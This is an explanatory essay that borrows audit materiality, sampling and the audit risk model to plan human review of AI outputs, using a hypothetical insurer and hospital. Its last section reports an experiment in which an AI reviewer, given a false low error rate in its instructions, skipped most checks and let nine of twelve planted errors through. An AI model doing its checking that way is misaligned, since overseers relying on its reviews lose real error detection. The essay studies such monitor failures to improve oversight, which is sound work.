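# Allocating Human Review of AI Outputs with Audit Materiality and Sampling

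## Why AI output outruns human review, and what auditors do about a similar problem

Allocating human review means deciding which outputs of an AI system people will check, and how closely, when there are too many to check them all. The outputs may be code changes, insurance decisions, medical summaries or letters to customers. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem. They examine a small share of the millions of transactions behind a set of accounts, then give an opinion on the accounts. Their profession has written rules for choosing which transactions to examine and for what an auditor may conclude from them.

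### How large the shortage is

The best measurements come from software, where the tools log who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reads before they go in) at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers reached that goal in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

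The company closed most of that gap with software. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. People also commented less often in the reviews they still did. Reviews with at least one human comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half.

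Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not cluster after AI-written changes. He et al. take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reversals and quick fixes don't capture slower damage. The lost reviews may not have been catching much, or the code may contain errors that nobody has run into yet. The firm was also enthusiastic about AI tools and set no cap on what developers could spend on them, so its figures are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

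Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, reports that 77.8% of developers had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. But in the data behind *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which cover between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, people kept reviewing about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, though the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts produce it. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change, so people can keep reviewing the same share of changes while giving them less attention.

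Adding AI reviewers has not so far reduced the human workload. After projects on GitHub adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also provides no evidence that AI review removes the volume problem, though this may be because overloaded teams are more likely to use it. How much evidence of quality an automated check provides is a separate question.

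*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, puts the constraint as an inequality:

$$V \times L \le C$$

Here *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* the reviewer time that one output needs, and *C* the reviewer time available. AI can raise *V* faster than hiring and training can raise *C*. Once the inequality fails, some outputs go unread or *L* shrinks, and the company that He and colleagues studied shows signs of both. If a fraction *p* of the outputs are wrong and reviewers catch a fraction *d* of those errors, they catch *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). If a fixed staff reads a random selection at constant depth, *d* falls in inverse proportion to *V*. The number of errors caught then stays the same while the number missed rises, so an organisation that judges its AI by the errors it catches would not notice the increase.

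### What an audit concludes, and from what

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts as a whole are fair "in all material respects", meaning free of errors large enough to change a reader's decisions. The auditor does not vouch for each transaction. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1000* requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute.

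The international equivalent, *International Standard on Auditing 200* from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), is more explicit about the limits of an audit. Auditors are not expected to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to zero, partly because they have to finish in a reasonable time at a reasonable cost. A serious error found later does not by itself prove that the audit was bad. But difficulty and expense do not justify skipping a procedure that has no alternative or accepting unpersuasive evidence. An organisation short of reviewers that adopts this tolerance for risk also takes on these obligations. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* bases sampling on a trade-off between the cost of examining everything and the harm from a wrong conclusion. Where that trade-off does not justify accepting some uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data".

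The PCAOB's *AS 1105* gives auditors three ways to select what they test. They can test every item, which makes sense when there are only a few very large items or when software can run the test on all of them. They can pick specific items, such as all those above a certain amount or those with a history of error. Or they can test a sample to judge some characteristic of the whole. Auditors may project results from a sample onto the untested items, but not results from items they picked by hand.

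In practice, firms combine these approaches. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), compared seven large firms and found that all of them let their teams pick out key items (individually large or risky ones), review all of those, and sample the rest. The samples can be small. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* describes a £31.5 million balance at the highest risk grade, with a working error limit of £1.2 million and no other evidence to rely on. For this balance, the firms' calculators gave sample sizes of between 71 and 79 items.

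Some international auditing standards may soon change. Cohn (2026) reported in August, in *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*, that the board that sets them had proposed revising three. The proposals cover audit evidence and responding to risk, and were still open for comment late that month (Umesh, 2026, *IAASB opens new engagement options on audit proposals*).

### An insurer with 100,000 decisions a month

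A hypothetical insurer uses AI to decide 100,000 claims a month, totaling $50 million. The 500 claims above $10,000 total $10 million, and the other 99,500 total $40 million, or about $400 each. Staff can properly review 1,500 decisions a month, so reviewing them all would take about 67 times the staff. Unknown to the firm, 390 of the decisions (0.39%) are wrong.

The *population* is all the outputs the firm wants to draw a conclusion about, here one month's 100,000 decisions. The *sampling unit* is the item it selects for review, normally a decision. The firm could also treat each of the 50 million dollars as a unit and review the claim that each selected dollar belongs to. Reviewers would then check large claims more often.

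*Sampling risk* is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than reviewing everything in the same way would. It shrinks as the sample grows. *Non-sampling risk* is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, and a larger sample does not fix it. The PCAOB's example is an auditor who examines a document containing an error and fails to recognise the error, which could also happen if the auditor examined every document. According to the same paragraph (an amended version takes effect on December 15, 2026), planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That looks optimistic for AI review under pressure, because an approval without comment looks the same in the log whether the reviewer read the output carefully or not at all.

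The *confidence level* is how often a method's bound would hold if someone repeated the sampling many times. At 95%, the bound fails at most one time in twenty. The FRC explains the term differently, as the probability that a balance is free of material error. Most people want to know that probability, but a sample alone is not enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how likely errors were before anyone looked. International standards do not fix the confidence level. The seven firms generally want 90–95% where the risk is significant and 33–50% where it is low, from all their evidence combined.

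### Correcting errors and measuring them

Review hours can go to correcting individual errors or to finding out how much error there is, and the two uses compete.

If the insurer's staff pick their 1,500 decisions at random and recognise every error they meet, they should find about six errors (1,500 × 0.0039 = 5.85). After they fix those, about 384 wrong decisions still go out to customers. This is almost useless as a way of correcting errors, because a random review of 1.5% of the outputs removes on average 1.5% of the errors.

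The sample is much more useful as a measurement. Six errors in 1,500 is 0.4%, which points to about 400 wrong decisions in the month. This estimate is close to the true 390 partly by luck, since about 94% of such samples would contain between two and ten errors, giving estimates from 133 to 667. So the firm also needs the *upper error limit*, the largest error rate still consistent with the sample at the chosen confidence level. For six errors and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.79%, because at that true rate a sample of 1,500 would contain six errors or fewer only one time in twenty. The firm can now put a ceiling of about 790 on the month's wrong decisions, where before it had no figure. The limit barely depends on the size of the population. If the AI decided a million claims at the same error rate, 1,500 random reviews would support the same 0.79% limit, though they would correct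 only six of 3,900 errors.

Suppose the reviewers instead check the 1,500 decisions that look most suspicious and find that one in ten is wrong. They correct 150 errors, 25 times as many as before. But the 10% error rate applies only to the decisions they checked, so the firm can't use it to estimate the errors in the other 98,500. Those might contain 240 errors, as they do here, or 2,400. This is why auditors may not extrapolate to the rest of a population from items they selected for a particular characteristic.

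Auditors pursue both purposes. IFAC's standard has them direct effort to the areas where they most expect trouble and also test populations. To keep the two separate, the auditor removes the items examined in full from the population before sampling, projects the sample's errors onto the remaining items, and adds the two results. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 50 items out of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatement. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000, to which the auditor adds any errors found in the items examined in full.

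For the insurer, reviewing all 500 large claims would cover a fifth of the money with a third of the reviews, leaving 1,000 reviews for the other 99,500 decisions. If those decisions have about the average error rate, a typical sample would contain four errors, and the upper limit on their error rate would be about 0.92%, compared with the 0.79% that 1,500 random reviews gave. The insurer would be certain about the large claims but would know less precisely how often the other decisions go wrong. He and colleagues list how to allocate scarce human attention across AI output among the open questions, and at least this part of it can be calculated.

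### Where the comparison with accounts is doubtful

Insurance claims suit audit methods better than most AI output does, because each claim has a dollar amount. An auditor measures an error as the difference between the recorded amount and the correct one, but a code change or a summary of a medical file has no recorded amount. Counting lines or words is a poor substitute, since one wrong line can take down a service and do more harm than a hundred clumsy ones. Even for claims, the dollar error is an imperfect measure of harm, since wrongly refusing someone $300 for medicine may be worse than overpaying someone else by $300.

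Many outputs also lack an agreed right answer. Auditors judge misstatements against a reporting framework, so two auditors who disagree can refer to the same text, and the insurer's reviewers can use the policy wording in the same way. Competent reviewers of a legal memo or a software design may have no such standard to settle a disagreement, and then the "error rate" depends partly on who did the reviewing. IFAC acknowledges that some items in financial accounts also allow a range of acceptable judgments, and that more auditing will not remove the variation. Whether AI work differs from accounting in kind or only in degree probably depends on the task.

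An AI system can also change between one output and the next, through a new model or an edited instruction, whereas the accounts under audit usually cover a period that has closed. Three new frontier models came out during the 28 months that He and colleagues studied, and the company's logs did not record which one a developer was using. If the insurer switches models on the 16th, a random sample across the month still bounds that month's error rate. But only half of the sample comes from the new model, so the bound on that model's error rate is much weaker, and the new model will handle all of next month's claims.

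## Setting how much error may go undetected

The insurer should set a limit on wrong decisions before its reviewers start, so that it can judge whether 390 a month are too many. Auditors call their limit *materiality*, the total error above which people relying on the accounts could make different decisions. An organisation using AI can copy most of the steps auditors take to set it.

### How auditors arrive at a number

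An auditor first asks who relies on the accounts. For a listed company that is mainly investors, and the PCAOB's standard on materiality, *AS 2105*, uses the US Supreme Court's test. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. For a public body, the main readers are often legislators and regulators. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the British edition of the international standard, lets auditors assume that readers know something about business and understand that an audit works to a materiality level. Auditors consider these readers only as a group and ignore how an error might affect a particular person, which is a problem when that person is someone whose claim an AI has refused.

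Next the auditor picks a benchmark, a figure those readers watch, such as profit, revenue, total expenses or assets, and applies a percentage to it. The international standard gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit, and it allows higher or lower figures. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies, and its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) generally sets materiality at 3% of total assets or total expenses, whichever is greater. The PCAOB sets no percentage but requires the auditor to specify an amount, because the auditor has to plan the testing around it.

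Audit firms differ widely in how they set materiality. In its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017), the FRC, a regulator, compared the internal guidance of eight firms and applied it to an imaginary company with £500 million of net assets. Materiality based on net assets could range from £1 million to £25 million, depending on the firm and the auditor's judgment. A higher figure means less audit work. At one real company, the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) challenged the proposed figure as too high, which led to a lower materiality and a higher fee.

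### Why auditors work to a lower limit

Auditors plan their tests of individual accounts and types of transaction around *performance materiality*, a figure set lower than materiality for the accounts as a whole. If they looked only for errors big enough to matter on their own, they would miss small ones that add up and leave no margin for errors that nobody finds. Suppose an auditor with an overall materiality of $500,000 tests four accounts against that same limit. Each could pass with $300,000 of error, for a total error of $1.2 million. The FRC calls the chance of this "aggregation risk". Setting performance materiality below overall materiality reduces this risk but does not remove it.

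Auditors again use judgment to decide how much lower to set this figure. The firms in the FRC's 2017 review mostly allowed between 40% and 80% of overall materiality, and set a lower figure when the risk was higher or the company's controls were weaker. Three of them advised a lower figure for the first year with a new client. According to the FRC's *Snapshot 2*, an analysis of 396 auditors' reports issued in 2021, the most common choice was 75%, though one firm used 50% in more than a third of its sampled reports. GAO generally uses only one-third, because errors can turn up anywhere in an agency's many accounts and the tests are imprecise.

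Auditors also keep a running list of the errors they find, but can omit "clearly trivial" ones, meaning those too small to matter even when many are added together. The eight British firms set this threshold at no more than 5% of overall materiality, and GAO generally sets it at no more than 5% of performance materiality. Auditors still list an error below the threshold if its nature makes it important.

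### Small errors that are material anyway

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor had concluded that the errors were immaterial because no item was misstated by more than 5%. The bulletin accepts the 5% threshold as a first step but says that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, puts the company in breach of a loan agreement, raises managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. The PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* gives the example of a small illegal payment that could lead to a large liability.

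The staff also considered how precisely the item can be measured. An error in something countable is harder to excuse than an error of the same size in an estimate. For the insurer, a wrong sum on an itemised bill is an example of the first, and a debatable valuation of a damaged roof is an example of the second.

Auditors should judge each error alone, then all of them together. A material error is still material if an opposite error elsewhere offsets it. A company that materially overstates its revenue has misled its readers even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and reports the correct profit.

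These rules apply mainly to errors the auditor has already found. According to both the PCAOB and the international standard, it is not practical to design tests that would find every error that matters only because of its nature. An AI team that uses a dollar limit to decide how many outputs to review has the same problem. Its sample may by chance include a discriminatory refusal of a $90 claim, but the team did not choose the sample size to make that likely.

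### The insurer's limits

The insurer's finance director relies on the total of its claim decisions being about right, the regulator relies on the firm treating customers lawfully, and each customer relies on the decision about their own claim. The finance director is the closest to an auditor's usual reader, so the first limit on undetected error can be in dollars.

The unit of harm is then a dollar wrongly paid or wrongly refused, and the benchmark is the $50 million that customers claimed in the month. Using the amount paid instead would be a mistake, because refused claims would be valued at zero and wrong refusals would not count. Materiality at 1% of the benchmark is $500,000, and performance materiality at 75% of materiality is $375,000.

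The 1% is a convention, and other conventions give very different answers. The guidance that the FRC collected in 2017 for the listed companies and similar bodies that matter most to the public ranged from 0.25% to 5% of revenue or expenses, which would put the insurer's materiality between $125,000 and $2.5 million. GAO's percentages would give $1.5 million, with a working limit of $500,000. That working limit is looser than the insurer's, even though GAO sets it at one-third of materiality rather than 75%. It is probably better to return to the definition of materiality and ask the finance director what total error would lead to different action, such as changing the reserves or switching the AI off. If the answer is $300,000, that is the materiality, whatever percentage it works out to.

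The average claim is $500, so materiality equals 1,000 average claims decided wrongly for their full amount, and the working limit equals 750. The random sample in the previous section gave an upper bound of about 790 wrong decisions. That many errors of average size would total less than materiality but more than the working limit, so the insurer would need more evidence before accepting the month's decisions.

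But errors vary in size. If the 390 actual errors were all of average size, they would cost $195,000, well within both limits. But the 500 largest claims average $20,000 each, so 25 completely wrong decisions among them would use up the whole $500,000. The insurer can't tell from the number of errors whether it is within a dollar limit unless it also knows how large they are.

The $125,000 between the two limits has to cover any error the review misses. If reviewers miss a quarter of the error by value, a month that appears to contain $375,000 of error really contains $500,000, which uses up the whole margin. Following the first-year advice, the insurer could set the lower limit at 50%, or $250,000, for the first months of a new AI model, because it has no record of how that model goes wrong.

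The clearly trivial threshold from auditing works badly when reviewers apply it to single errors. The threshold is 5% of $500,000, or $25,000, and none of the 99,500 smaller claims exceeds $10,000, so reviewers could ignore every mistake in those claims. But one $400 error in a sample of 1,000 of them projects to about $40,000 across all 99,500. The insurer should therefore project an error across all the claims before deciding whether it is trivial. A ten-cent rounding difference on every claim would still be trivial, since it adds up to only $10,000 over the month.

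Overpayments and wrong refusals need separate treatment. If the AI overpays some customers by $200,000 and wrongly refuses others $200,000, the insurer's total payout is correct even though the errors add up to $400,000. By the SEC staff's reasoning, the two should not cancel. Auditors must also set a lower materiality for any type of transaction where a smaller error would change readers' decisions, and the insurer could do the same for refusals, with a limit of, say, $100,000 a month. Each extra limit requires enough reviews in that class to show that the insurer is meeting it, so 1,500 reviews a month can support only a few.

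The insurer needs an annual limit as well as a monthly one, because a limit of $500,000 a month permits $6 million of undetected error a year. The SEC staff warned that immaterial errors can recur until their cumulative effect is material.

Whoever runs the AI system has a reason to prefer a high limit, because it means less review and fewer bad results to explain. LexBlog reports that the SEC's chief accountant has cautioned companies, auditors and audit committees to put aside any bias that a reasonable investor would not share. The insurer's simplest precaution is to have someone outside the AI team set the limits in writing before anyone sees the month's errors.

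### Outputs with no dollar value

Some outputs, such as summaries of patients' files, have no recorded amount. Reviewers usually grade each error by severity instead, give each grade a weight and add up the points. For AI-written code, the grades might range from untidy naming, through a fault that users notice, to one that loses customers' data.

The figures here are invented. A hospital tries two AI systems, each of which writes 10,000 discharge summaries, and clinicians check every summary. System A makes 400 minor errors (a wrong date that affects nothing), 30 moderate ones (an omission that leads to a repeated test) and 2 severe ones (a missing drug allergy). System B makes 100 minor, 30 moderate and 8 severe errors. The hospital has decided it could accept harm equal to 10 severe errors per 10,000 summaries.

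| Weights (minor / moderate / severe) | System A, points | System B, points | System A, as severe errors | System B, as severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 / 25 | 600 | 450 | 24 | 18 |
| 1 / 10 / 100 | 900 | 1,200 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 / 10 / 1,000 | 2,700 | 8,400 | 2.7 | 8.4 |

The same summaries, with the same errors, give different results under the three sets of weights. Under the first, both systems fail and B is better. Under the second, A passes and B fails. Under the third, both pass and A is much better.

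Treating severe errors as worse makes the limit easier to meet because the hospital set its limit in severe errors, so raising their weight makes each minor error count for less against the limit. If the hospital had set the limit at 1,000 minor errors instead, heavier weights would have made it harder to meet. Both systems would pass with the first set of weights, only A with the second, and neither with the third. A hospital that revises its weights has to revise its limit as well, or it will change its standard without noticing.

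Heavy weights also make the total depend on a few grading decisions. With the third set of weights, regrading one of System A's errors from moderate to severe raises its total by 37%, and two clinicians could easily disagree about how to grade one error.

The hospital can still tell which system is better without agreeing on exact weights. The two systems made the same number of moderate errors. A made 300 more minor errors than B, and B made 6 more severe errors than A, so A is better if one severe error is worse than 50 minor ones. Most clinicians could judge whether it is, and if the severe error is a missing allergy and the minor ones are harmless wrong dates, most would presumably say yes. It is harder to decide whether either system is good enough, because reasonable people might choose weights that lead to different verdicts. In that case, it seems more honest to set a separate limit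 for each grade of error and report the three counts than to publish a single score.

### When a total is the wrong test

Adding up errors assumes that the harm from each one doesn't depend on the others. This is roughly true in accounting, where two $300 errors make $600, but less true of AI decisions. The insurer's 390 errors would be an ordinary business expense if they fell at random, but if they all fell on customers with the same disability, the insurer might be breaking discrimination law, even if the total in dollars were the same. In software, a change that removes a safety check and another that lets bad data in may each be harmless until both are running.

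The SEC staff's list partly addresses this, because it treats an error as more serious if it affects regulatory compliance or falls in an important part of the business. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and a reviewer who sees six errors in a month is unlikely to notice that they all affected people with the same disability.

Some errors are also intolerable regardless of the total amount of error. If a fatal error has any finite weight, some number of wrong dates must count as equally bad, and many people would reject that equivalence however large the number. They could set the limit for fatal errors at zero, but reviewers can find no fatal errors in a sample when some remain in the outputs they didn't check, so rare severe errors need methods other than sampling.

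### Duties owed to one person

Auditors disregard the effect of an error on any single reader. But some laws protect individuals, and an acceptable average does not satisfy those laws.

The EU's AI Act sets a strict rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces on camera footage. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, with some exceptions, an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person. Acting on 10,000 matches would therefore require at least 20,000 human checks, even if the system's error rate were only 0.1%.

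For other high-risk systems, the article is less strict. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use and to disregard or reverse its output, but they don't have to check every decision. It is unclear whether reading a random 1.5% of decisions would count as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. The insurer might pass a checklist but fail an experiment if its reviewers overlook most errors.

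These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Annex III includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An insurer would first have to establish whether its claims system falls under one of the listed uses.

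The General Data Protection Regulation is older and already applies. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. If the insurer's AI refuses someone $5,000 for an operation, that person may be entitled to have a human look at the refusal, even if 99.61% of the insurer's decisions are right.

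An auditor would respond by taking such outputs out of the population, reviewing every one, and applying the limit to the rest, much as auditors already do with key items. This works well when the organisation can identify the outputs without first knowing that they are wrong. It can pick out every biometric match, every refusal above a certain amount, or every summary for a patient with a known allergy, but not the harmful mistakes that look like ordinary outputs.

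Full review also takes up reviewers' time. Suppose the insurer checks all 500 large claims, and 1% of its customers, about 1,000 people with smaller claims, ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Together these use all 1,500 available reviews, leaving none to sample the other 98,500 decisions. The requests can't replace a sample, because customers seldom complain about being overpaid. The insurer would have to hire more reviewers or give the AI fewer of the decisions that carry a right to human review.

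## Giving credit for automated checks

Suppose an insurer short of reviewers has a second AI, the checker, that compares every claim decision with the policy and corrects those it judges wrong before they go out. If the checker works, staff should need to review fewer decisions. Auditors likewise do less checking of their own when a company has good internal controls (its own procedures for preventing or catching errors), and they have a formula for this trade-off.

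### The audit risk model

$$AR = IR \times CR \times DR$$

*Audit risk* (AR) is the chance that a material error remains in the accounts and the auditor does not notice it. *Inherent risk* (IR) is the chance that a material error would arise without controls. *Control risk* (CR) is the chance that the controls then fail to prevent or correct it, and *detection risk* (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it too. The auditor chooses an acceptable AR, assesses IR and CR, and solves for DR. A higher DR allows a smaller sample.

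The insurer reviews all 500 large claims, so it samples only from the other 99,500, worth $40 million. Errors in these claims are material if they total more than the working limit of $375,000. The insurer accepts an AR of 5% and cautiously sets IR at 1, which assumes that the AI's errors would always be material if nothing checked them. Without credit for the checker, CR is also 1 and DR must be 5%. The standard formula for sampling by value then requires 320 reviews that find no errors. If the insurer sets CR at 0.4, DR can rise to 0.05 / 0.4 = 12.5%, and 222 such reviews are enough.

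If CR was really 0.8, DR should have been 6.25%, which requires 296 reviews. Because the insurer stopped at 222, its audit risk is 0.8 × 0.125 = 10%, twice what it meant to accept.

| CR the insurer assumes | DR allowed | Reviews needed | Audit risk if CR is really 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 320 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 6.25% | 296 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% | 222 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 148 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 74 | 40% |
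| 0.05 | 100% | 0 | 80% |

Each time the insurer halves its assumed CR, it saves about 74 reviews but doubles the risk it runs if the assumption is wrong. If large claims and customers' requests have used up all 1,500 reviews, the checker is enough on its own only if its CR is 0.05 or less.

An audit risk of 5% means that 5% of all months have a material total error and are accepted anyway. The share among accepted months is higher. Suppose CR really is 0.4. Out of 100 months, 40 then still have a material total error after the checker has finished, and the sample misses 12.5% of those, or five. If the insurer also accepts all 60 good months, five of the 65 accepted months (7.7%) have a material error. If it wrongly rejects some good months, the share is higher still.

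### How audit firms give credit

The seven firms in the FRC's *Audit sampling* (2023) set a confidence level for each class of risk, which all their evidence combined must reach. The last column applies those levels to the insurer's smaller claims, assuming the sample is the only evidence.

| Risk class | Confidence required | Insurer's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% | 246–320 |
| High | 80–90% | 172–246 |
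| Medium | 70% | 129 |
| Low | 33–50% | 43–74 |

Many firms then assign a confidence level to each of the other kinds of evidence. They assign 40–60% to comparing a recorded figure with the auditor's own prediction, depending on how close the two have to be, and 20–60% to data analytics, depending on how sophisticated it is. The FRC gives no range for controls, and at most firms the auditor chooses only whether to rely on them. An auditor typically picks these options from a drop-down menu, and the firm's calculator returns a smaller sample.

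These confidence levels look more exact than they are. The FRC points out that they come from statistics about populations and do not transfer easily to procedures that have no statistical basis. Its worked example also combines them in a questionable way, adding 60% confidence from controls to 30% from tests of individual items to reach the 90% that the same diagram gives for high-risk balances. Confidence of 60% leaves a 40% chance of missing a material error, and 30% leaves a 70% chance. If the two kinds of check fail independently, both miss the error 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the time, so the combined confidence is 72%.

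Adding the percentages is right only if the controls and the sample never catch the same error. At the other extreme, if the sample caught only errors the controls had already caught, the combined figure would stay at 60%. To reach 90% by multiplying, the sample must provide 75% confidence, which for the insurer means 148 reviews instead of 39. The diagram is a generic illustration, so the firms' calculators may well multiply, but anyone who copied the diagram into a spreadsheet for AI review would end up with about a quarter of the sample they need.

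The FRC also reviewed past inspection findings and eight inspections then under way. It found several cases in which auditors had claimed more evidence from other procedures than they had obtained, and so had tested too few items to reach a conclusion. In two cases they had tested more than necessary. The auditors usually did not explain why they thought the other work justified the credit. They were trained, had their firm's guidance and were subject to inspection, so an AI team that sets its own CR will probably do worse.

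### What control risk means for a checker

CR is the chance that a *material total* of errors gets past the checker, not the share of errors that gets past it. If the insurer finds that its checker catches 60% of errors by value, it therefore can't conclude that CR is 0.4.

If the AI's original errors in a month come to $600,000, a checker that misses 40% leaves $240,000, which is under the $375,000 limit. If they come to $1.2 million, the same checker leaves $480,000, which is over it. The remaining errors exceed the limit whenever the original errors exceed $937,500, so CR is the share of bad months in which that happens. CR therefore depends on the AI as much as on the checker, and could be anywhere from 0 to 1 for a checker that always misses 40%.

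The insurer's 390 wrong decisions could be the errors that such a checker missed. In that case, the AI first made 975 errors, worth $487,500 at the average claim size, and the checker corrected 585, leaving 390 worth $195,000. A sample of the decisions that went out already reflects those corrections. If the sample has six errors in 1,500, the estimate is about 400 wrong decisions, and multiplying that by 0.4 to report 160 would count the corrections twice.

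The same double counting can happen at the planning stage. On their own, 222 reviews without an error support only 87.5% confidence, and the rest has to come from separate evidence about the checker. If the insurer also uses those reviews to conclude that the checker is good, it counts them twice.

Separate evidence is hard to collect. According to the FRC, audit firms test 10 to 60 instances of a control that runs many times a day, and most expect no failures. Twenty-five tests without a failure show, with 90% confidence, that a control fails less than about 9% of the time. This suits a control such as a manager's signature, which is either there or missing. But the insurer's AI gets fewer than one decision in 100 wrong. If the insurer tests its checker on 25 random decisions, 78% of such samples will contain no errors, and a checker that approved everything would pass those tests.

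The insurer has to test the checker on decisions it knows are wrong, either by planting errors or by saving real ones from earlier months. Catching 25 out of 25 would then be evidence that the checker works, but only on the kinds of error in the test. The test would measure the share of errors missed, and the insurer would still have to work out how often the missed errors add up to a material amount.

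Estimating CR directly takes even longer. Suppose the insurer follows ten months in which the AI's original errors were material, and in four of them the errors left after checking were still material in total. That gives a CR of 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.74. At 0.74 the insurer would need 288 reviews a month, so ten months of work would have saved it 32 reviews a month, and it may well have replaced the AI by then.

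### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Unrelated errors tend to produce a steady total. If the AI makes about 975 of them a month, totaling $487,500, chance alone will almost never raise that total to $937,500, the point at which the checker leaves too much error uncaught. A month that bad needs a common cause, such as a new version of the AI that misreads a clause.

Suppose the AI misreads a rule on deductibles and overpays 3,000 customers by $150 each, or $450,000. If the checker runs on the same underlying model and misreads the rule in the same way, it corrects none of these payments, and they alone exceed the limit. The checker's 60% record on scattered mistakes doesn't predict how well it catches mistakes it shares with the AI. Its CR could be close to 1 in the months for which the insurer wanted protection.

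The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms that build such tools, is more hopeful. It recommends using one language model to review another's output because different models have different abilities and biases. It also says that a model can meaningfully review its own output if its instructions for the review set different priorities. Self-review is plausible for slips such as a miscopied digit, which a second reading will often catch. It is less plausible when the model has misunderstood the policy, because new instructions do not supply the missing knowledge. A model from another company may help, but two models can learn the same mistake from similar training data.

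The formula still works for a dependent checker if CR is the chance that the checker fails *given* that the AI's errors add up to a material total. Measuring the checker on ordinary errors gives the wrong figure for CR. To test for shared blind spots, the insurer could save the AI's past systematic mistakes and see how many the checker finds.

### What AI reviewers do in practice

A checker's performance can also depend on what it is told about the work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short briefs drafted by a smaller model. Each brief gave nine figures from the accounts of three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and a missed error as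 ten hours. With those values, checking every line saves time overall when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught all 12 when the instructions gave the true rate. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average and none for 29 of the 40. It missed nine of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

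A warning did not help much. In a third run, the instructions again gave 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then looked up nothing, and seven errors got through. Without the warning, the false figure had raised the reviewer's miss rate from 0% to 75%. The reviewer could fix errors, since across the three runs it corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line exposing it.

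The reviewer was arguably following its instructions, because at a 3% error rate and those prices a full check costs more than it saves. That makes the result more worrying for an organisation that relies on CR. If the AI gets worse and nobody updates the error rate in the checker's instructions, IR and CR rise together, while the insurer's formula still contains last quarter's numbers for both.

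The experiment is small, covers one reviewer model and uses planted errors. With between one and nine lookups allowed, the reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company but only 44–67% of the other kinds of errors. A team that tests its checker mainly with easy errors will therefore give it too much credit. Lijo could not compare planted errors with natural ones because the drafting model made no mistakes in 140 briefs.

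One simple precaution is to leave the error rate out of the instructions. When Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts. Lijo also cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, while warning against it did not.

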